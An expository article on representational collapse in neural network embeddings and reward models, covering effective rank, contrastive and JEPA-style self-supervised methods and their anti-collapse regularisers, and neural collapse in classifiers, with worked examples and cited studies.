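# Representational collapse in learned embeddings and reward models

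## What it means for a representation to collapse

Representational collapse is a failure in which a neural network represents inputs with the same or nearly the same vector even though they differ in ways that matter for its use. The vector is a list of numbers from which the network computes its output. Much of the research on collapse concerns networks that learn from unlabelled images, but it also occurs in text embeddings and in reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes collapse as convergence to "a trivial solution or low-rank subspace", meaning that the vectors for a whole dataset shrink to one point or spread along only a few directions. Two inputs can also share a vector while the rest of the data stays well spread.

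### Encoder, representation and score head

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. The encoder, written φ, is the part that maps an input x to a vector φ(x), called the representation, or embedding, of x. The numbers in this vector are its coordinates, and there are usually hundreds or thousands of them. For example, Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, used a text encoder whose output has 1,024 coordinates and an image encoder whose output has 1,280.

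A further function turns the representation into something a person can use, such as a class label or a predicted word. When the output is a single number for how good something is, this function is the score head g, and the score is r = g(φ(x)). A very simple score head might add the first coordinate of φ(x) to twice the second, so φ(x) = (0.2, 0.9) would give a score of 2.0. Developers often put a new head on an encoder taken from an existing network. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a pretrained language model with a thin score head as a popular design for reward models.

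### Kinds of collapse

A collision occurs when two distinct inputs have exactly the same representation. For example, an encoder might represent a sentence by counting how often each word appears, ignoring word order. It would give "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vector because they contain the same words.

In a near-collision, the two vectors differ, but by too little for the number format or the next layer to separate them. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so it stores 1 and 1.00000001 as the same number. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) gives 10⁻⁷ as the typical relative tolerance for deciding whether a measured quantity counts as zero in this format. The next layer can fail to separate vectors that differ by much more than that. If two inputs have first coordinates of 1.000 and 1.001 and agree everywhere else,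 a head with a weight of 0.5 on that coordinate gives them scores 0.0005 apart, which is a tie for most purposes. A head with a weight of 1,000 gives them scores a full point apart. Whether vectors this close count as a near-collision therefore depends on the head, unlike an exact collision, which no head can separate.

In complete collapse, the extreme case, the encoder gives every input the same representation. For example, it might return (0.3, 0.7) for every photograph in the collection.

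In dimensional collapse, the representations differ, but they vary along far fewer directions than the vector has coordinates. For example, if every vector an encoder produces has the form (t, 2t, −t), the vectors have three coordinates but vary along only one direction. Different inputs can still have different values of t, so no two inputs need to share a vector. *Learning to Compress* (2025), a paper on text embeddings made from language models, describes this pattern as a small number of effective dimensions carrying the data while the others are linear combinations of them, and looks for it in the embeddings of 60,000 samples.

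Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) plotted complete and dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to give matching outputs for two randomly altered versions of the same photograph, and they limited the final output to two coordinates. Without any safeguard, the outputs fell on a single point (complete collapse). When the researchers rescaled each coordinate to a fixed variance, the outputs spread out along a line (dimensional collapse), and when they also removed the correlation between the coordinates, the outputs filled the plane. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's features from before the output layer. Its accuracy was 28.56 per cent for the point, 69.52 for the line and 72.45 for the plane. Even the point beat the 10 per cent expected from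 guessing because the features used by the classifier came from before the collapsed layer. Collapse to a line removes only one direction when there are two coordinates, and the gap between the correlated and decorrelated versions was much wider with 128 coordinates, at 70.85 against 84.41 per cent.

### Why later layers cannot recover a merged difference

If a representation φ maps inputs a and b to the same value, then h(φ(a)) = h(φ(b)) for every function h, because h receives the same input both times. This holds whether h is a single weighted sum or a hundred-layer network, and however many examples it was trained on. If h includes some randomness, its outputs for a and b still have the same distribution. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same word counts, so a classifier that uses only those counts and answers "the dog" when asked who did the biting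 will be right about the first sentence and wrong about the second.

Information theory has a more general version of this. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowledge of A reduces uncertainty about B. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, apply a standard result, the data processing inequality, to the layers of a network. With X for the input, Y for the quantity to predict, h₁ and h₂ for an earlier and a later layer, and Ŷ for the prediction, it gives

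I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;h₁) ≥ I(Y;h₂) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ).

Information about Y cannot increase from one layer to the next. This covers partial losses as well as exact collisions, since an encoder can make two inputs harder to distinguish without mapping them to the same representation.

The inequality assumes that each layer takes its input from the previous layer alone. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer past later ones. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) point out that the individual layers of such a network need not form a chain, although its larger blocks do. A difference between inputs that one layer erases can then reach the output through a skip connection. Further training of the encoder can also separate inputs that it had merged. The argument applies to anything a system computes from φ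 alone while φ is fixed.

### When merging is harmless

An encoder that never gave two inputs the same vector would be of little use. A picture of a handwritten 7 still shows a 7 when shifted two pixels to the left. An encoder that gives both pictures the same vector discards only the digit's position, which isn't needed to recognize it. *A Differential Topological View of Challenges in Learning with Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) models such irrelevant variation as an equivalence relation, which groups inputs that are interchangeable for the task. Giving two inputs the same vector does no harm if the task calls for the same answer on both.

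Achille and Soatto put this in terms of information. Their name for a variable that affects the input x but has no bearing on the target y is a nuisance; formally, n is a nuisance when I(y;n) = 0. A representation z is sufficient if it keeps everything the input has to offer about the target, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y), and it is minimal if it holds as little information about the input as any sufficient representation can. For a sufficient representation and a nuisance that reaches z only through the input, Achille and Soatto prove that

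I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the information in the representation beyond what the task requires, and it limits how much information about any nuisance can remain. Suppose an input consists of a shape, round or square, and a colour, red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. Each attribute carries one bit. If the task is to name the shape, I(x;y) is 1. An encoder that keeps both attributes has I(z;x) = 2, which leaves room for one bit of nuisance information, in this case the colour. An encoder that keeps only the shape has I(z;x) = 1 and no room for the colour, so it is sufficient and minimal. If the task is instead to sort the objects by colour, the second encoder's representation holds no information about the target, because red and blue objects of the same shape are represented identically. Whether this merging counts as collapse therefore depends on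 the task.

Tishby and Zaslavsky go further and argue that a network must compress its input to perform well on inputs outside its training data. When a representation can take K distinct values and there are n training examples, the information it appears to carry about the target can exceed the true amount by a margin that grows with K/√n, so a very detailed representation may look informative only because the sample is small. This is a worst-case bound, and it does not show that every network that performs well compresses its input. It is still a reason to want some merging, and to worry mainly about encoders that people reuse for tasks with different requirements.

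### The covariance spectrum and effective rank

Dimensional collapse is a matter of degree, and the usual way to measure it starts from the covariance matrix. For N representations z₁, …, z_N with mean z̄, this is

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix give the variance of the representations along a set of perpendicular directions. Listed from largest to smallest, they form the spectrum. An eigenvalue of zero means that the representations do not vary in that direction. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) studied SimCLR, which trains an image network to pull together the vectors for two versions of one image and push apart the vectors for different images. They trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and computed the spectrum of its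 128-coordinate embeddings of images held back from training. Some of the 128 eigenvalues dropped to zero.

The ordinary rank of the matrix is the count of values above zero. Garrido and colleagues call that definition too rigid for practical use, because rounding error alone can change the count. It also treats a direction with a millionth of the variance like a direction with half of it. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother measure in 2007 for problems in signal processing. Applied to the covariance spectrum, it takes the share of the total variance in each direction, computes the entropy of those shares (a measure of how evenly they are spread) and raises e to that power:

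pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ,  effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25, or 1.386, and the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, is 4. If the shares are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large share contributes 0.030 to the entropy and each small one 0.046, for a total of about 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero values are the same.

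Published figures follow different conventions. Dinh and Vo use shares of variance, as above. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) does too, computing them from the squared singular values of the centred representation matrix. Garrido et al. and De Melo Costa et al. use singular values without squaring them, which gives the weak directions more weight. Under this convention, the second example is about 2.23 on centred data instead of 1.18.

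Effective rank also does not depend on overall scale. Shrinking every representation towards the mean by a factor of a million leaves the shares unchanged, so vectors close to complete collapse can still have an effective rank of 4. Effective rank also does not show whether two particular inputs have the same representation. If the representations of a thousand inputs are split equally among the four corners of a square, their effective rank is 2, the maximum for two coordinates, even though only four of the representations are distinct.

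### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model scores a response or outcome. Developers usually train it on many human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and the score is computed from its internal vector at the end of the text. That vector is the representation φ(x,y) of prompt x and answer y.

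The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which makes the probability that A beats B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),  σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the answer the annotator preferred and r_l is the reward of the other. Reward differences of 0, 1 and 3 give the preferred answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95, and the corresponding losses are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes.

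When two answers have the same representation, the reward gap between them is zero, the predicted probability is one half, and the loss stays at 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. Dong and colleagues give a small example with three answers and two yes-or-no features. An encoder that keeps only the first feature merges two of the answers. Annotators prefer one of these to the other only a third of the time, but any reward built on the encoder gives a probability of one half. If the encoder is frozen, more comparisons of the same pair do not help the head. The loss gradient, which is used to adjust the head's weights, is proportional to the difference between the head's gradients at the two representations, so it is zero when the representations are identical.

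Several other terms sound similar. Model collapse is the decline in quality of generative models trained on synthetic data from earlier models. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a generator's outputs. Reward collapse occurs when a reward model trained on rankings gives every prompt the same distribution of scores, so it concerns scores rather than representations. Neural collapse does concern representations. Late in a classifier's training, the representations of all examples in a class gather at one point, and the class points spread out evenly.

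## How self-supervised training collapses and what prevents it

Self-supervised training teaches an encoder from unlabelled data by setting it a task whose answer comes from the data itself. A common task uses two views of one input, such as two different crops or recolourings of a photograph, and the loss is low when their representations match. With x and x′ for the two views, a simple version is

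L = E ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²,

where E denotes the average over inputs and alterations.

An encoder that gives every input the same vector has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value for a squared distance. This constant solution is complete collapse, and training can easily drift towards it because shrinking all the vectors lowers the loss. Halving every vector divides the loss by four. Many methods rescale the vectors to length 1, which stops the shrinking, but a constant vector of length 1 still gives zero loss.

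An encoder that records which animal a photograph shows and ignores the crop also has zero loss, so training needs something besides this loss to favour that informative encoder over a collapsed one.

A related design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses a small network called the predictor to compute the representation of a hidden part of the input, or of the next video frame, from the representation of the visible part. The constant solution exists here too, because constant encoders and a predictor that copies its input give a perfect loss (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer, 2025, *JEPA for RL*).

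### Negatives

SimCLR adds pairs of different images, known as negatives, to the loss. For a batch of N images, where zᵢ and zᵢ′ represent the two views of image i, Jing and colleagues write this loss (InfoNCE) as

L = −Σᵢ ln [ exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) / ( exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2) ) ].

The fraction is close to 1 when the two views of an image are much closer together than different images are. A constant encoder makes every exponential 1 and the fraction 1/N, so in a batch of four, each image contributes ln 4, or 1.39, to the loss. If the two views of each image coincide and different images lie at a squared distance of 8, each image contributes only ln(1 + 3e⁻⁴), about 0.05, so the constant solution is no longer a minimum.

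This protection depends on the batch size. With a batch of one there are no negatives, so the fraction is 1 and every encoder has zero loss. Negatives also do not stop the encoder from discarding a property that the alterations change. If training recolours photographs at random, the two views of an image differ in colour, and the loss is lower when the representation omits colour. That would make the representation poorly suited to judging whether fruit is ripe, though it does no harm when classifying dog breeds.

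### Why directions disappear despite negatives

Negatives prevent complete collapse, but SimCLR embeddings still collapse along some directions. Jing and colleagues give two explanations, which they work out for linear networks.

One is strong augmentation, augmentation being the usual name for the random alterations. For a single linear layer z = Wx, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights according to

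dW/dt = WX,  X = Σ₀ − Σ₁.

Here Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same image. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)e^{Xt}. Suppose images have a variance of 1 along some direction and the augmentation has a variance of 3. The eigenvalue of X is then −2, and by t = 3 the weight along that direction has shrunk to e⁻⁶, or 0.25 per cent, of its starting value. The weight grows along a direction that the augmentation does not change. Jing and colleagues simulated this with a 16 × 16 weight matrix and noise in eight directions. When the noise was strong, some of the matrix's singular values vanished. Losing these directions is harmless if the augmentation varies only features that later tasks don't need.

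The other explanation applies even when the augmentation is weak. With two linear layers, z = W₂W₁x, the directions of the two layers line up during training. The strengths σ₁ and σ₂ of a direction in the two layers then follow

dσ₁/dt = c σ₁σ₂²,  dσ₂/dt = c σ₂σ₁²,

where c is the size of X along that direction. If both layers start with the same strength σ, it grows at the rate cσ³, so strong directions pull far ahead of weak ones. With c fixed at 1, a direction that starts at 0.5 reaches 2.24 by t = 1.9, while one that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.102. In a single layer both would have grown by the same factor. The weak direction does not shrink, but the embeddings end up varying so little along it that their covariance is close to low-rank. This is an implicit bias of the layered network, since nothing in the loss asks for low rank.

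Both derivations assume plain gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. Jing and colleagues note that in a nonlinear network, what counts as strong augmentation depends on more complicated properties of the data and on the network's capacity.

SimCLR places a small network called a projector between the encoder and the loss, and users discard it after training. Jing and colleagues trained a standard image network on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's output. Accuracy was 66.5 per cent with a two-layer nonlinear projector, 61.1 with a linear one and 51.5 with none. Without a projector, the 2,048-coordinate representation collapsed along some directions. When they removed the projector and applied the loss to only a fixed block of the representation's coordinates, accuracy was 62.7 per cent. This result supports their account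 of the linear projector, but they say their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear one works.

### A predictor, stop-gradient and a slow copy

BYOL and SimSiam, both from 2020, use no negatives. BYOL has a predictor q and a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, φ̄. In simplified form, leaving out the rescaling of vectors to length 1, its loss and update rule are

L = E ‖q(φ(x)) − sg(φ̄(x′))‖²,  θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ,

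where θ and θ̄ are the weights of the encoder and its copy. The stop-gradient, sg, means that training treats the term inside it as a fixed target and adjusts only φ and q. Dinh and Vo used τ = 0.996 in their JEPAs, and at that value the old weights still account for half of the copy after about 173 updates. SimSiam keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient but uses the current encoder in place of the slow copy.

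The constant solution still has zero loss under this rule, so these devices only make training less likely to reach it. According to a 2021 analysis by Tian and colleagues, cited by Jing and colleagues, the predictor helps prevent complete collapse because its directions align with those of its input's correlation matrix. Dimensional collapse can still occur.

The devices do not always prevent complete collapse either. Kenneweg and colleagues trained an agent on Cart Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using only screen images. Their encoder turned the last three frames into 64 coordinates, and they used a two-layer predictor, a stop-gradient and a slow copy with τ = 0.99. When only the prediction loss trained the encoder, the encoder mapped all inputs to the same embedding and the agent's score never rose, although the embeddings sometimes recovered with longer training.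 Adding a loss term that encouraged variance prevented the collapse, and so did letting the agent's own learning signal reach the encoder. The evidence is five runs per configuration on one small task.

### Variance and covariance terms

The term that Kenneweg and colleagues added is

L_reg = −min(1, (1/d) Σⱼ Var(zⱼ)),

where d is the number of coordinates and Var(zⱼ) is the variance of coordinate j across the batch. A constant encoder has zero variance and gets no credit from it. But the term depends only on the average variance. With 64 coordinates, one coordinate with a variance of 64 and 63 constant ones would earn full credit, so dimensional collapse remains possible.

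VICReg, from 2021, sets a minimum for each coordinate separately and also penalises correlation between coordinates. Besides the loss for matching views, it uses

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)),  c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²,

where C is the covariance matrix of the batch and ε is a small constant. The variance term v penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below 1. The covariance term c penalises coordinates that repeat each other. Both are necessary, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues in which fixing the variance alone left the outputs on a line.

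Barlow Twins, also from 2021, works with the correlation Rᵢⱼ between coordinate i of one view and coordinate j of the other:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} Rᵢⱼ².

The first sum makes each coordinate agree across the two views, and the second makes different coordinates carry different information.

These losses rule out complete and dimensional collapse in the layer where they apply, if training drives the variance and covariance terms low enough. They do not prevent collisions, in which different inputs get the same embedding. For example, if a thousand inputs are split equally among the four points (±1, ±1), each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the covariance is zero, so neither term adds a penalty.

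### A prescribed distribution

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025, prescribes the whole distribution of the embeddings. Its regulariser, SIGReg, pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Comparing distributions directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many random directions and compares each one-dimensional result with a standard bell curve. For a direction a and N embeddings, the penalty is proportional to

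∫ | (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t a·zₙ) − exp(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt.

The first expression inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected embeddings, which encodes their full distribution. The second is the characteristic function of the standard Gaussian, and w(t) is a weight. LeJEPA adds this penalty to the prediction loss and does not use the stop-gradient or the slow copy.

The four corners satisfy a variance and covariance penalty but fail this one. Projecting them onto the first coordinate gives +1 and −1 equally often, so the projection's characteristic function is cos t. At t = π, this function equals −1, while the Gaussian's equals 0.007.

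An encoder can still merge different inputs when its representations are perfectly Gaussian. Suppose each input has two independent properties, u and v, that both follow a standard Gaussian. If the encoder outputs only φ = u, its output has exactly the prescribed distribution, but all inputs that differ only in v get the same representation. Dinh and Vo also point out that SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of representations but not their distribution given a particular context, so it does not ensure that the targets are predictable.

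### When training escapes the constant solution

De Melo Costa and colleagues studied what decides whether a JEPA leaves the constant solution early in training. In their mathematical model the encoder, its slow copy and the predictor are all matrices, and the encoder starts close to zero, where every input has the same representation. Under an assumption that lets the system split into independent directions, two quantities govern each direction. The drive γ depends on how strongly the visible part of the input correlates with the target. The decay σ depends on the variance of the visible part and on the square of the predictor's weights. With μ = γ/σ, and β for the speed at which the copy follows the encoder, the growth rate λ of a direction solves

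λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0.

If μ is above 1, one solution is positive and the direction grows. With β = σ = 1, μ = 2 gives a growth rate of 0.41, while μ = 0.5 gives rates of −0.29 and −1.71, so the direction dies out. If the copy is ten times slower (β = 0.1) and μ is 2, the growth rate is still positive but only 0.08. In this model, slowing the copy changes the speed of escape or collapse but not which one occurs.

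The predictor's starting weights affect the outcome. Multiplying them by α multiplies the drive by α and the decay by α², so μ scales as 1/α. Hiding more of the input also tends to lower μ. VICReg and SIGReg lower the threshold μ must exceed, and weight decay on the encoder raises it.

The number of directions with μ above 1 is an upper limit on how many can emerge. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared this count with the effective rank of the trained embeddings across 810 runs on three tabular datasets. The correlation was about 0.91 on two of them and 0.62 on the third, where the strongest directions in the data had nearly equal variances. Among runs that left most of the input visible, those with large predictor weights had an average effective rank of 5.9 and a normalised accuracy of 0.586, compared with 16.3 and 0.872 for those with small weights. The runs with large weights still had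 a lower final training loss (0.031 against 0.098), so a low loss is not evidence that a JEPA has learned anything.

The theory suggests starting the predictor close to the identity, so that it initially passes its input through almost unchanged. In a 30-epoch trial on ImageNet with five random seeds per method, De Melo Costa and colleagues measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features:

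| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Image JEPA | 25.2 | 107 |
| with SIGReg | 29.2 | 186 |
| with near-identity predictor | 31.7 | 189 |
| with both | 32.2 | 207 |

The near-identity predictor has almost the same effective rank as SIGReg but is 2.5 points more accurate, so rank does not determine accuracy. The condition μ > 1 is proven only for the linear model. Tripling training time narrowed the gain on ImageNet.

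*PEIRA* (2026) introduces another method for learning predictive encoders from two views and proves that collapse is not a stable equilibrium of its training. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, the effective rank was about 248 out of 256 at the projector's output and about 1,283 to 1,314 out of 2,048 at the encoder's, for every tested value of the method's parameter λ. The tested values of λ were well below the level at which the theory predicts that directions disappear, so the experiment does not test that prediction.

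### Collapse before the regularised layer

Regularisers such as SIGReg usually act on the projector's output, while later tasks often use the encoder's output. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the encoder's output can degrade even when a regulariser constrains the projector's output. The paper studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, on four simulated control tasks.

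Their projector contains batch normalisation, which subtracts each coordinate's batch average and rescales the result. Suppose the encoder represents two inputs as (100, 1) and (100, −1). The shared part, (100, 0), accounts for 99.99 per cent of the total squared length. Batch normalisation removes it and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are well separated. Adding the same vector to both representations would not change this result, so a loss computed after the projector has no gradient that could reduce the shared part. In the models that Sun and colleagues tested, differences between inputs initially made up about 0.01 per cent of the squared length of the encoder's representations. After one epoch with SIGReg, they made up 3 to 5 per cent, compared with 30 to 42 per cent at the projector's output.

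SADL adds a penalty on the encoder itself:

S = [ln((q + ε)/(k + ε))]₊²,

where []₊ replaces negative values with zero. The demand q combines how well the projector's output satisfies the regulariser with how much that output varies between inputs. The supply k is the smaller of two scores, one for the variation in the encoder's output and one for how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The penalty is zero when supply meets demand.

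To count collapses, Sun and colleagues trained models from ten random seeds and compared each with a reference model from the same seed. The reference model used a different implementation of attention, the operation that combines parts of the network's input. The two implementations compute the same function but round differently, and in one seed the first detectable difference was a gradient error of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. For each model, they took the smaller of the normalised effective ranks at the encoder and the projector. They recorded a rank drop when this value was below the reference model's with 95 per cent confidence, estimated by resampling the test data.

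| Training | Rank drops | Prediction loss | Control success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 10 of 10 | 27.09 | 24.1 |
| SIGReg | 5 of 10 | 1.86 | 31.9 |
| SIGReg and SADL | 0 of 10 | 0.017 | 65.0 |
| Reference (SIGReg, other attention) | – | 0.78 | 32.0 |

The reference models were themselves weak. At the end of training, differences between inputs made up only 9 to 22 per cent of the squared length of their encoders' outputs, compared with about 99 per cent with SADL. A rank drop therefore means doing worse than an already weak model. Half of the models with SIGReg had a rank drop, yet they matched the reference in average control success. SADL doubled control success, which is stronger evidence for the method than the number of rank drops.

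The exact form of the penalty may matter less than where it acts. In a related world model, a variance and covariance penalty applied directly to the encoder avoided degradation in all fifteen runs. Its best success rate was close to SADL's (94.75 against 95.42 per cent), but its worst run was lower (87.4 against 91.2 per cent). SADL also does not reliably restore models that have nearly collapsed. Sun and colleagues continued training each such model both with and without the SADL penalty. At the default strength, one model reached 46.9 per cent success with the penalty and 25.3 without it, while another reached 22.5 with it and 24.2 without. If the encoder is exactly constant, the penalty has no gradient and cannot reverse the collapse.

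### Prevention without a large batch

SimCLR needs other images in the batch, and VICReg and Barlow Twins need enough of them to estimate variances and correlations. That is a problem for medical scans, where one three-dimensional image can fill a processor's memory. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, avoid the dependence by storing a trainable vector eᵢ, called an anchor, for each of the N training examples. With representations and anchors at length 1, the loss is the sum of three terms:

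- view to anchor: the average of 1 − zᵢ·eᵢ;
- view to view: the average of 1 − zᵢ·zᵢ′;
- anchor to anchor: (1/(N(N−1))) Σ_{i≠j} max(0, eᵢ·eⱼ)².

The loss only pulls the encoder's representations towards the other view and the anchor. The anchors repel each other across the whole dataset at every step, whatever the batch contains. If all representations and anchors shared a single point, the view terms would be zero but the anchor term would be 1.

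Almpanakis and Kreshuk tested batches of 1 to 64 on seven two-dimensional and six three-dimensional medical datasets. They classified each three-dimensional scan by the label of its nearest neighbour among the embeddings. With a batch of 4, IConE had a balanced accuracy of 63.6 per cent on these scans, compared with 55.8 for the best of seven other methods and 50.8 for VICReg. With a batch of 64, its lead over VICReg was smaller, at 62.5 per cent to 59.1. VICReg was the most accurate method on the two-dimensional datasets at the larger batch sizes, so IConE's advantage is mainly with small batches.

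The anchor term compares every pair of training examples, which takes little compute for 5,000 examples but would require about 10¹² comparisons for a million. Almpanakis and Kreshuk suggest applying VICReg's penalty or SIGReg to the anchors instead, which changed accuracy by only one or two points in their tests. The anchors also keep every training example distinct, even those that differ only in irrelevant detail.

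### Why language may be harder than images

Dinh and Vo argue that text pushes a model towards collapse more strongly than images do. A JEPA predicts one vector, and under squared error the best prediction is the average of the possible targets. The pixels around a hidden patch of sky leave few possibilities for the patch, so the average is close to the actual target. In "She ordered a ___", the missing word could be coffee, salad or taxi, and the average of their representations may not match any sensible completion.

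The expected loss separates into two parts:

E‖ẑ − z‖² = E‖ẑ − E[z | context]‖² + E[Var(z | context)],

where ẑ is the prediction and z the target. A better predictor reduces the first part but cannot reduce the second while the representations are fixed. If two equally likely words have representations +1 and −1, the best prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. If the encoder moves them to +0.1 and −0.1, the loss falls to 0.01. Merging the alternatives thus makes the task easier. Because of the stop-gradient, training does not adjust the targets directly, so this merging has to reach them through the slow copy.

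To test the argument, Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 ImageNet images and another on 100,000 English sentences, for 15 epochs each. In the text model, predictive information levelled off early and the targets varied widely for a given context. Training then became unstable, effective rank fell, the representations grew more alike, and the model performed poorly on other tasks. The same thing happened with five different samples of sentences. The image model kept a healthy effective rank.

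The comparison does not isolate language as the cause. The image encoder had 32 layers and the text encoder 24, and the researchers chose a learning-rate schedule that made the collapse slow enough to observe. They also estimated target variance differently, using 16 completions from a language model for each text and altered versions of the hidden region for each image. The argument applies only to training objectives that predict a single vector. Standard language models predict a probability for every possible next word, so they do not have to average different completions, such as "coffee" and "taxi", into one vector.

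### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether the slow copy prevents collapse. Kenneweg and colleagues adopted it because it had prevented collapse in earlier work, but in the model of De Melo Costa and colleagues it affects only the speed. The collapse on Cart Pole happened despite a slow copy, which fits the second view.

In Jing and colleagues' experiments, the projector protects the encoder's representation from dimensional collapse, while according to Sun and colleagues, it keeps the encoder's degradation from showing up in the loss. These findings conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Jing and colleagues used the covariance matrix, which subtracts the mean and so cannot reveal a large component that all inputs share. But the encoders that Sun and colleagues tested had a low effective rank even after the mean was subtracted, about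 15 to 17 out of 192, so a projector does not guarantee a well-spread representation. The networks, data and losses also differed, and neither study shows definitively when a projector helps.

Researchers disagree about whether the target or the predictor causes collapse in text models. Dinh and Vo attribute it to predicting a single vector, and conclude that a text objective has to preserve several plausible completions. In De Melo Costa and colleagues' model, a weak correlation between context and target lowers μ, but smaller predictor weights can raise it again. Training a text JEPA with a near-identity predictor would help to separate these explanations. If the embeddings still collapsed, ambiguous targets would be the more likely cause.

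## Collapse from labels, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A classifier cannot reach a low loss by giving every input the same vector, because it has to produce different outputs for different classes. But its loss does not reward distinctions within a class. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the encoder can give a Siamese and a tabby the same vector without raising the loss, even though someone who reuses the encoder later may need to tell them apart. Fine-tuning a language model on one task can remove distinctions in a similar way, and so can reinforcement learning, where the training target keeps changing.

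### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase the loss keeps falling, and the representations in the last hidden layer approach an arrangement with four properties:

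- All examples of a class gather at one point, the class mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as wide as possible.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The network assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(C−1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the means form an equilateral triangle in a plane. If the triangle is centred at the origin and each mean has length 1, the means can be placed at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The boundaries between the classes are three rays from the centre, each halfway between two means. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

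C points in this arrangement vary along only C−1 directions. If the classes are equally common, the variance is the same in each direction, so the vectors from a fully collapsed ten-class encoder have an effective rank of 9 even if they have 512 coordinates. They distinguish the ten classes but retain no other information about the input.

### Why cross-entropy leads to this arrangement

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps adjusting the network even on examples it already classifies correctly.

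Most explanations of neural collapse use a simplified model that treats last-layer representations as free vectors of limited length instead of the outputs of a network. For a given final layer, the loss on an example then depends only on its vector and label, so the best vector is the same for every example of a class. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and the vector for a Siamese cat has a component of 0.6 along a direction that encodes breed. Its component along the direction that separates cats from other classes can then be at most 0.8. Removing the breed component allows the other to grow to 1, which lowers the loss.

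Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, proved that equal spacing is optimal in a version of this model with one unit vector uᵢ per class. If the final layer's weights are αuᵢ, the loss is

L = Σᵢ ln [ 1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(α(uᵢ·uⱼ − 1)) ].

The loss falls as the cosines uᵢ·uⱼ become more negative, but their average cannot be below −1/(C−1). This is because the squared length of the sum of the vectors equals C plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs of different classes, and it cannot be negative. Because the exponential curves upwards, unequal cosines give a higher loss than equal ones with the same average. The loss is therefore lowest when every cosine equals −1/(C−1), which is possible when the vectors have at least C−1 coordinates. For three classes and α = 1, the loss per class is 0.37 with the vectors 120 degrees apart, 0.46 with them at 0, 90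 and 180 degrees, and 1.10 with all three at the same point.

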